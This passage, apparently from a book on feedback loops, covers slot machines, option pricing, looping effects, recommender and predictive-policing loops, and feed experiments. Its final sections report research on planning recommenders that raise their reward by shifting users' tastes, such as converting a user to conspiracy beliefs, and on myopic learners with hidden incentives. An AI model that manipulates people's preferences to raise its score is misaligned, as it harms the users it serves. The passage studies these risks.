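People did most of the updating in this loop. Up to 300 people, including artists, mathematicians and engineers, might work on one game, and managers decided which machines to buy and where to put them. The length of a cycle depended on what they were changing. A new kind of game had to be developed, sold and installed, which must have taken many months at least. Moving machines around a casino was faster. By the late 2000s, casinos could download a different game, stake or payout rate to a machine from a central server, so this part of the cycle could take minutes.

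In a 2007 demonstration, a software company described how a casino rearranged its machines in response to gamblers' behaviour. Maps of the casino's floor over five days showed that women under 30 moved from one side of a popular group of machines to the other at the same time every evening, and that men over 50 took the seats the women had left. The managers found that the men were coming out of a nearby show and pestering the women, so they built a separate area with the machines the women liked and advertised it to them by post. Profits returned to their earlier level and then exceeded it.

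If the company's account is accurate, the managers were controlling revenue in the strict sense, because something disturbed it and they acted until it recovered. They used software that drew maps and their own judgement about what to build.

Schüll describes the players as having a goal too, which was to regulate their moods with the machines. That can also be control, since an anxious player plays until the feeling fades, but it is control over the player's own state. No single player kept anything about the casino near a chosen value, and many failed to control their own spending. Mollie said that the more she gambled, the wiser she got about her chances, and the less able to stop. The casino and the players influenced each other, but it was mostly the casino that controlled the players.

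The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, argued in 2010 that the problem lay in the people who abused the machines, not in the machines themselves. Schüll follows Latour in rejecting this, because addiction develops between a person and a machine. But she disagrees with him about responsibility, because the gambler uses the machine to act on herself, while its designers and managers use it to act on other people. The designers and managers are also the ones who can change the terms of the interaction.

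### A formula that changed prices

Financial markets provide a loop in which no company chose the outcome. A call option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what such a contract should cost. For the simplest kind of option the price is

C = S · N(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · N(d₂)

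where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the current share price, K is the fixed price in the contract, T is the time left in years, and r is the interest rate. N(d) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below d. σ is the volatility, which measures how much the share price moves. If the share price and the fixed price are both $100, the option has a year to run, and interest is zero, a volatility of 20 percent gives an option price of about $8, and 30 percent gives about $12.

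The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the formula came to fit the exchange's prices because the market changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate, and because traders used the theory in arbitrage (profiting from differences between prices). In their account, the fit did not come from discovering a pattern that already existed.

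Traders could buy printed sheets of the formula's prices and carry them onto the trading floor. Suppose a sheet gave $8 for an option that was selling at $9. A trader would sell the option and buy about 0.54 of a share, so that a small rise in the share price would earn roughly what the option lost. If the theory was right and the trader kept adjusting the holding, about $1 of profit would remain. As more traders sold, the option's price would fall toward $8. Traders also bought options priced below the formula's value, which pushed those prices up. The formula worked rather like the public forecasts that come true once people react to them.

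This loop did not need AI, but computers helped it a great deal. MacKenzie notes in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that the theorists worked mainly with pencil and paper, and that anyone with standard mathematical tables could calculate the formula's values by hand. But traders who wanted prices for many options every day needed a computer.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent. Some large investors had been using *portfolio insurance*, a technique based on option theory, to limit their losses. As prices fell, it required them to sell more and more share-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the market. This was reasonable for a few investors, but when many do it, their selling can lower prices further and trigger more selling. If each 1 percent fall leads to sales that cause a further fall of *g* percent, the total is

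1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A 1 percent shock becomes about 1.1 percent when *g* = 0.1 and 2 percent when *g* = 0.5. As *g* approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

It is uncertain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. MacKenzie (2006), in a separate article on option theory, says only that it possibly made the crash worse. If it did, he would call it *counterperformativity*, in which people's use of a theory makes the world less like the theory. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example of how hedging with a model can undermine the model's assumptions, such as the formula's assumption that share prices move without sudden jumps.

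Option prices fit the formula less well after the crash. Traders still used it, but they no longer believed one of its assumptions. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the fit by calculating the volatility implied by the price of each of several options on the same asset. The results should match, because they all measure the volatility of that asset. Before the crash they roughly did, but afterwards options that protected against a large fall implied a higher volatility than the rest.

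The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) warned that the claim that economists "perform" markets can be too easy to satisfy. People make markets, so any theory they use will affect a market somehow. The events of 1987 are evidence against the opposite extreme, the idea that any formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. The formula's fit got worse while it was still famous and in daily use. A formula with no basis would also have let traders profit at the expense of everyone who relied on it.

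Until 1987, arbitrage kept option prices near the formula by counteracting departures from it, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Traders closed the gap between prices and the formula as a side effect of trying to make money. The market as a whole therefore came close to controlling that gap, while individual traders controlled at most their own risk. Portfolio insurance was also an attempt at control. Each investor tried to keep their own losses below a limit, but together they may have made everyone's losses larger.

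### People who react to a label

Institutions also change people by classifying them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. Experts define a kind of person, and people who learn that they belong to it may change how they see themselves and how they behave. The experts then revise their description because it no longer fits.

His main example was multiple personality. Before about 1970, psychiatrists had reported few cases, usually with two or three personalities. After popular books and films about the condition came out and therapists began looking for it, therapists diagnosed thousands of patients, many with more than a dozen personalities each. The official description changed in turn, and in 1994 American psychiatrists renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder.

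Hacking contrasted people with quarks, whose behaviour does not change when physicists call them quarks. Critics replied that other things change in response to classification too. If doctors classify an infection as bacterial, they prescribe antibiotics, and the bacteria may evolve resistance. Hacking answered that bacteria do not change by learning what doctors think of them, whereas people can accept a label, resent it or campaign against it.

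In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made "pathological gambling" an official diagnosis, which presented the problem as a failure to resist one's own impulses. According to Schüll's *Addiction by Design*, the gambling industry welcomed the diagnosis because it implied that only a small minority had a disorder and everyone else could gamble without worrying. Most of the gamblers Schüll interviewed described themselves as addicts or compulsive gamblers. This is consistent with a looping effect but does not establish one, since they might have gambled in the same way whatever their behaviour was called.

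It is hard to separate a looping effect from better detection. A rise in diagnoses after a new definition may mean that people have changed, or that doctors have started to notice what was already there. The increase in the number of personalities per patient is stronger evidence of a looping effect, because a wider search for an unchanged condition would not obviously produce it. Even so, it is evidence of influence rather than deliberate control, since psychiatrists were not trying to keep the number at any level and many found the increase embarrassing.

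### Who gets to change the design

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1993 that research on the social construction of technology left out power. Researchers who list the groups that shaped a design can easily miss people who had no say in it, and they often stop when the design settles, before its effects on people's lives become clear.

Winner had earlier described a case that illustrates both points. In the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine for harvesting tomatoes. It handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tomatoes that were tougher and less tasty. The machine suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine, the tomato and the large growers had become suited to one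 another. The design affected farmworkers more than anyone, but they had no way to get it changed.

Klein and Kleinman raise a related objection in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They call the approach "agency-centered" because it explains a design more by the actions of groups than by the institutions that constrain them. Rosen (1993) also questions, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, whether the approach can deal adequately with the conflicts between groups that are supposed to drive development.

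The bicycle's later history supports them. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, whose rider leans back with the pedals in front. Racers had been won over by a faster machine in the 1890s, but this time the sport's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, responded by adopting a definition of a racing bicycle in 1934 that excluded recumbents. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) argue that a "super actor" helped to close off the recumbent before its design could develop. Unlike the riders of the 1880s, the governing body exercised control in the strict sense, because it had both the wish and the authority to restore the accepted form of the bicycle when a new machine disturbed it.

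## Ranking and recommendation systems that learn from clicks

A social media feed can change its order after a single click because software makes the updates that slot-machine designers made by hand. By contrast, the Union Cycliste Internationale did not change its rules until the year after Faure's record.

### From a click to the next ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. It works in a cycle:

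1. The software logs what users do, such as clicks, purchases and the seconds they spend on a post.
2. A model uses the log to estimate how likely each user is to respond to each available item.
3. The software sorts the items by that estimate and shows the highest.
4. The user responds to some of them.
5. The responses go into the log, and the model retrains.

One way to make the estimates became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that began in 2006. It describes each user and each item by a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. The predicted score for user *u* and item *i* is the sum of the products of their numbers:

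s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Training sets the numbers to fit the log, so nobody has to decide what they mean. For illustration, let there be two, one for cycling and one for cookery, and let a user's numbers be (0.8, 0.2). A cycling video at (1, 0) scores 0.8, a cookery video at (0, 1) scores 0.2, and a video about cooking on a bicycle tour, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5. The user clicks on the touring video. The software counts a click as 1, so its prediction was 0.5 too low. A common rule then moves the user's numbers by a fraction of the error times the item's numbers. With a fraction of 0.2, they become

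(0.8, 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.85, 0.25)

Every cookery video now scores 0.25 instead of 0.2, even though the user has never clicked on one. Newer systems often use neural networks to produce the two lists but still compare them in much the same way.

The click log is a skewed record of what people like. Users can't click on a post they never saw, so a missing click may mean only that the software ranked the post too low. Posts near the top also get more attention whatever their quality, and the extra clicks raise their scores. Even with perfect predictions, a tiny difference in score can decide which post gets the top place and most of the attention.

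### The loop as coupled equations

De Pasquale and colleagues treat the user and the recommender as two systems, each with an internal state that depends on the other's output. In simplified notation:

- User: x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))
- Recommender: m(t+1) = F(m(t), y(t)) and r(t) = G(m(t))

Here x is the user's tastes or opinions, r is the recommendation, y is the user's response, and m is what the model has stored. The function f describes how recommendations change the person, and F describes how responses change the model. Similar equations describe how the people who make the content shift toward whatever draws responses.

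This loop can close even if recommendations don't change the user's tastes (f ignores r), because recommendations still affect clicks, clicks affect the model, and the model affects the next recommendation. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the software is then learning without steering. Click logs alone are poor evidence that f depends on r, because either learning or steering can raise clicks.

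In a simple example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation pulls it part of the way toward itself:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t)

The recommender shows r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, someone who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations, while someone who starts at 0.49 falls to 0.17.

This drift happens because the recommender shows posts more extreme than the user's own opinion. Personalisation alone would not cause it, since the equation leaves the user's opinion unchanged if r always equals it. Whether showing more extreme posts increases engagement depends on what people respond to. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, assume that people engage most with posts close to their own opinion. Their recommender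 shows everyone the same item, so its best choice for immediate engagement is the average opinion, and nobody ends up outside the group's initial range of opinions.

In simulations of 1,000 networks of 20 users, the average user's opinion in the most sparsely connected networks ended only 0.5 percent away from where it would have been without the recommender, but the largest shift was over 90 percent. These are percentages of the opinion's value without the recommender, so even a small move, such as from 0.01 to 0.019, would count as 90 percent.

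One way to reduce the drift is to mix in random posts. If a fifth of recommendations come evenly from the whole range, the average recommendation to someone above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Their opinion then tends to hover around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, and opinions on the other side hover around 0.1. The two sides are less extreme but still far apart. More randomness would bring them closer but would reduce engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore prefer posts that offer a different viewpoint but match the user's other interests. They acknowledge that their example leaves out people who engage with posts because they find them offensive.

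The average interests of a platform's users can also change while each person's interests stay the same. In another example, a platform has 495 users from one group and 505 from another. Each round, members of the smaller group have a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation that keeps them on the platform, against 50 percent for the larger group. Newcomers replace those who leave, in proportion to the groups' shares at the start of the round. After ten rounds, the smaller group's share has fallen from 49.5 percent to about 26 percent, and the average user is more interested in what the platform offers.

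### When engagement outweighs the other goals

A recommender can also optimise for several goals at once, such as engagement and moderate opinions. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) ask which weights on those goals make the feedback loop settle. Opinions in their model can be positive or negative, and 0 is neutral. The model rewards the recommender when its recommendation has the same sign as the user's opinion. It penalises extreme opinions, opinions that differ from what they would be without the recommender, and strong recommendations.

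For one user and one topic, with an undisturbed opinion of 0, the cost at each moment is

cost = (p + d)x² + cu² − exu

where x is the opinion, u is the recommendation, e is the weight on engagement, and p, d and c are the weights on the three penalties. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = ex/2c. Substituting it gives

lowest cost = (p + d − e²/4c)x²

If the bracket is positive, strong opinions lower the recommender's score, so the best policy lets them settle. If it is negative, the recommender can score better at any given moment when opinions are more extreme. With c = 1 and p + d = 1, the bracket changes sign at e = 2. The condition for many users and topics has the same form. Meeting it guarantees stability, but a loop that does not meet it may still settle.

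A one-topic version of an example from Mariano and Frasca shows what can go wrong at the dividing line. Set c = 1, p + d = η² and e = 2η, which makes the cost (u − ηx)². The recommender can keep this at zero by always recommending η times the user's opinion. The user's own beliefs pull the opinion toward 0 and the recommendation pulls it toward u, so

dx/dt = −2x + u = (η − 2)x

With η = 1, the recommendation matches the opinion, and the opinion fades toward 0. With η = 3, the recommendation is three times as strong as the opinion, and the opinion grows without limit. The cost is zero in both cases, so the recommender's score doesn't show whether the opinion is fading or growing. In another of their examples, no best policy exists, because for some starting opinions the recommender can get ever closer to the lowest possible cost without reaching it.

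Real opinions can't grow forever, and a platform would run out of sufficiently extreme posts. The recommender in the model also knows everyone's opinions and social connections. In a follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca stay within the stable range and design recommenders that each use information about only part of the network. But engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders as control systems, so these results are more useful as advice to designers than as a description of existing feeds.

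A recommender can keep users' opinions stable by actively influencing them. If it penalises extreme opinions and adjusts its posts to make them more moderate, it controls opinions in the strict sense. A recommender that only maximises clicks may influence opinions just as much without keeping them within any particular range. Stability here, as in retraining, depends on how strongly one side responds to the other, and the condition would be the same if a human editor chose the posts using the same calculations.

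### A popularity loop that predicts nothing

A bestseller list creates a feedback loop without predicting anyone's tastes. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After rating a song from one to five stars, they could download it.

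The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds" and could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so each world repeated the same process from the same starting point, which is impossible with a historical case like the QWERTY keyboard.

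The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as a measure of its quality. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

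The experiment had two versions, with about 7,000 people in each. In one, songs appeared in a grid in random positions, so the download counts were the only clue to what others liked. In the other, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. The ranked column made success more unequal and less predictable. It combined two influences, since people may have clicked on the top songs because others liked them or because they came first. A later repeat with 2,930 people from different backgrounds gave similar results.

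Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested whether false popularity would correct itself. They ran the market until it had a ranking, inverted the download counts for some new visitors, and let the counts grow from there. Many songs kept their false popularity, but the very best ones eventually recovered. These visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

Each person could take part only once, so the feedback passed from earlier participants to later ones. This feedback changed what people chose, but the experiment could not show whether it changed anyone's taste in music. The software only counted and sorted, which a person could do by hand. A learned model adds a separate ranking for each person, so one listener's clicks can affect what that listener hears next.

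### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol, and the officers' reports become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an adapted version of Pólya's urn. Red balls stand for crime records from neighbourhood A and black balls for records from neighbourhood B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, and its colour decides which neighbourhood the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn, but no ball is added for the other neighbourhood, even if a crime happened there.

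If crime is equally common in both places, patrols can settle at almost any split, just as the original urn can. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, all the patrols eventually go to B. When B has a share *b* of the records, its expected share of new records is

11b / (11b + 10(1 − b))

which is larger than *b* unless *b* is 0 or 1. At an even split, B supplies 52.4 percent of new records, and at 90 percent it supplies 90.8.

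With rates this close, however, the process is very slow. If the two neighbourhoods start with equal records and the urn follows its average path, B reaches 90 percent only after A's records have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The process is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, which makes new ones count for more.

The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols assigned in proportion to these rates would spend 56.7 percent of their time in the first area. In 1,000-day simulations of the urn model where each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved toward 100 percent. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

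Their correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90 percent of the patrols, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. On an average day it then keeps

- from A: 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate
- from B: 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate

The number of patrols cancels out, so the records are proportional to crime. A police force could apply this correction without changing the prediction software, because it affects only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations with a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to another without the correction, but with it they centred on the right value, although they were still noisy.

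The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences more readily in A, the software will still predict more crime there. The model also assumes that residents don't react to the patrols, so it shows how a loop can distort its own measurements but not how it changes residents' behaviour.

Evidence from actual patrols is limited. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol. The trial did not test whether patrols would become more concentrated over several years.

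### Experiments on real feeds

To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have altered what some users see and compared them with similar users. They ran the largest such experiments around the 2020 US election with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked order.

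Guess and colleagues found that users given a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, or a tenth less on Instagram, than those who kept the usual feed. Users with the chronological feed also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

In a companion study of 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. Another experiment removed reshared posts. None of the three experiments changed political attitudes, as Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

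In February 2023, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the posts that the ranking system on Twitter, now called X, chose for 806 users and the posts that a newest-first feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62 percent in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the newest-first feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 percent. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the political posts in the newest-first feed.

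Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether posts expressing hostility to the opposing party or contempt for democracy change how people feel about that party. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to detect these posts and, for ten days, moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared a two-point shift to roughly three years of change in the United States as a whole.

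In a 2023 experiment, published in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching from the ranked feed to newest-first had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

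These results conflict less than they seem to. Switching to newest-first order changes many things at once, so on Facebook the harm from more untrustworthy posts could have offset any benefit from fewer uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post, which makes an effect on feelings easier to detect. Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions, which may fade. The experiments also covered different companies and years. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election in ways that reduced untrustworthy news, so the users who kept the ranked feed weren't seeing Facebook's normal one.

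The X experiment also suggests why turning a ranking off may have little effect. Users who saw the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching to newest-first order, so those accounts continued to shape their feeds. The Meta experiments studied people who had already used ranked feeds for years, so they may have missed changes that happened before the experiments began.

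In most of these experiments, researchers set the order of posts and measure the effect on users, but do not measure how changes in users alter later rankings. A newest-first feed removes part of the loop, since clicks no longer affect the order. Each experiment also changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, while everyone else, including the people who write the posts, stays on the old system. If that system encourages people to write angry posts, a user with a newest-first feed will still see those posts.

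A better test of the whole loop would pair users and show both the same posts, chosen using only one partner's clicks. If that partner changed more than the other, it would be evidence that a feed's responses to a user's clicks affect the user beyond the effect of the posts' content.

### Users who choose their clicks for the software

People also change what they click on because they know that software learns from their clicks. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want too many similar recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a theoretical paper, describes a platform that tries to fit each user to one of a few types, such as people who click only on horror films and people who click on anything. If a user likes horror and a few other films and clicks on all of them, the platform may class the user as someone who clicks on anything and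 show them a random selection. Clicking only on horror gets the user a better feed but leaves the platform with a less accurate picture of their tastes.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for this behaviour in an experiment with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657 of them, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song.

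Half of the participants read that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half read that the study was about the public's musical tastes. Before the second session, some also read that the software would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no such information. The player actually chose songs at random throughout both sessions, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in what the software had learned.

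People who read that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations also changed almost every kind of behaviour the researchers measured. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

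Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain most of the results, partly because the promise of recommendations had its own effect. One result fits their account less well. If people pressed the buttons to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that people who had nothing to gain may have carried over habits from real platforms.

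Many people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from software. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms so that a hospital's model will class them as high-risk and they will get extra care. Feed users, by contrast, often want the software to infer their preferences correctly, but they have only crude signals for correcting it.

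Click logs are a less reliable record of users' tastes when users choose their clicks to influence what the system shows them. If a company changes its ranking and these users work out how the new one responds, they may click differently even though their tastes are the same. Their old clicks then become a poor guide to their behaviour under the new system, and the company may wrongly conclude that their tastes have changed.

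The music experiment shows that people adjust their signals to a system they believe is learning. Its player never learned from them, so users could not find out whether their tactics worked, and the experiment leaves open how much control users have over a real feed. Someone who wants less cycling and ignores every cycling video has a goal and a way to pursue it. To show that this person controls the feed in the strict sense, a researcher would have to add more cycling videos and see whether the person's clicks made the feed remove them again.

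## Systems that plan ahead and can gain by changing the user

A listener who skips a song she enjoys, to keep similar songs out of her recommendations, gives up a little pleasure now for a better playlist later. Software can make the same kind of trade by showing a video that gets fewer clicks today because the viewer will click more next month.

A feed that shows someone more cycling videos because she clicks on them has adapted to her. Its score can also rise because the videos have made her a keener cyclist, in which case it has gained by changing her. Retraining alone doesn't optimise for this second kind of gain, but a system that maximises its total score over many rounds may accept a lower score early on to achieve it.

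### When changing a taste pays

Suppose a feed shows one video per round, and a video's score is the chance that the viewer clicks on it. Comedy clips (A) score 0.6 every time. A chess video (B) scores only 0.4 at first, but a single one gives the viewer a taste for chess, and chess videos score 0.9 in every later round.

A myopic system, which counts only the current round, compares 0.6 with 0.4 and always picks A. A planner counts later rounds too, but multiplies their scores by a discount factor *g*, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. The two totals are

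- always A: 0.6 + 0.6g + 0.6g² + … = 0.6 / (1 − g)
- B from the start: 0.4 + 0.9g + 0.9g² + … = 0.4 + 0.9g / (1 − g)

Multiplying both by 1 − g shows that B is better when

0.4(1 − g) + 0.9g > 0.6

which simplifies to 0.5g > 0.2, or g > 0.4. With *g* = 0.3, A is worth about 0.86 and B about 0.79. With *g* = 0.5, A is worth 1.2 and B 1.3, so the planner gives up 0.2 in the first round to change the viewer.

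The designers set clicks as the goal and chose a value of *g*. Nobody programmed the system to change her. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, occasionally tries B. When more clicks follow, it attributes part of the increase to B. It needs no concept of taste to do this, and the calculation would be the same if B had repaired a machine instead of changing a person.

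The viewer may be glad that she discovered chess. She might feel differently if B had been a gambling game, but the planner's score would not reflect that difference.

### Which version of the person should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies planners whose actions can change how people judge those actions. The paper uses θₜ for everything about a person at time *t* that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A recommender that maximises engagement over time adds up the rewards from each round, as the person would judge them with that round's θₜ.

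In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him a believer, so it earns 100 points each time after that. A system that looks three or more rounds ahead therefore scores best by converting him.

They also prove more generally that if the average reward after a change is higher than the best average without it, a planner with a long enough horizon will score best by making the change. The early loss of reward happens once, while the gain continues. The proof assumes that there are only two possible sets of preferences, that actions have predictable effects, and that the person can't change back.

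Judging every round by the person's original preferences would protect Bob if he started out as a sceptic. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him a believer, even if he later began to have doubts. It can also make people stop wanting what they originally wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

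Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found a flaw in each. One of the most cautious allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, this means the system can't do anything. A tutor or therapist might have the same problem, since changing people is part of the job and not every past or future self will approve.

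Making a system myopic does not solve the problem either. Suppose ordinary posts score 0.6 every round, while a clickbait headline scores 0.8 once and then leaves the user so distrustful that every later round scores 0.3. The myopic system picks the clickbait. A planner avoids it when

0.8(1 − g) + 0.3g < 0.6

which again means g > 0.4. The planner that would have changed the chess viewer's taste also protects this user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

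### Myopic systems that invest anyway

A system can also act as if it plans ahead when its designers meant it to consider only the short term. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise a system's score, and *hidden* if the system learns as though the incentive were not there. They were concerned that a small change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

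The test was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one extra point in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. But a program that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop. They trained many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated in the previous round scored an extra point, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation became common when the groups of learners were large.

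Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its records consisted mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. These records made cooperating look as good as defecting, although defecting always earned more in the current round.

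Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people become more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page and use the service less if the top article doesn't interest them. Recommenders trained with the outer loop were quicker at learning to predict clicks, but they also changed people's interests and the mix of users faster. Only recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate caused this extra change. Less accurate ones caused less change with the outer loop than without it.

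A possible remedy is to move the learners around, so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner takes its place. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

When people choose between systems by their long-term results, they can end up choosing one that changes its users, even if none of the systems plans ahead. Suppose a company tests ten such feeds for three months and keeps the one with the most returning users. It may have selected a feed that happens to make people harder to satisfy elsewhere. Slot-machine designers make the same kind of selection when they copy the games that keep people playing, whether or not they use a computer to do it.

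### A planner with simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead, using simulated users. These users gradually adopted tastes that the available content would satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

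The researchers scored the recommendations in three ways: by the users' current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last was a rough stand-in for having no recommender. These are averages over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
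| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planner with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner did best on the usual engagement measure and worst on the other two. It moved users' tastes into one narrow region, and the myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty reduced the planner's engagement score by about 30 percent and kept its recommendations much closer to what users had originally liked.

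To apply such a penalty, a company has to estimate tastes it can't observe. The researchers trained a model on simulated records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A planner trained with these predictions still did much better with the penalty than without it on the three scores combined.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a planner would gain by changing users' tastes, and they acknowledge that this is not true of every real setting. The results show that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one exists, but they don't show how often one exists in a real feed.

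### Steering real people's choices

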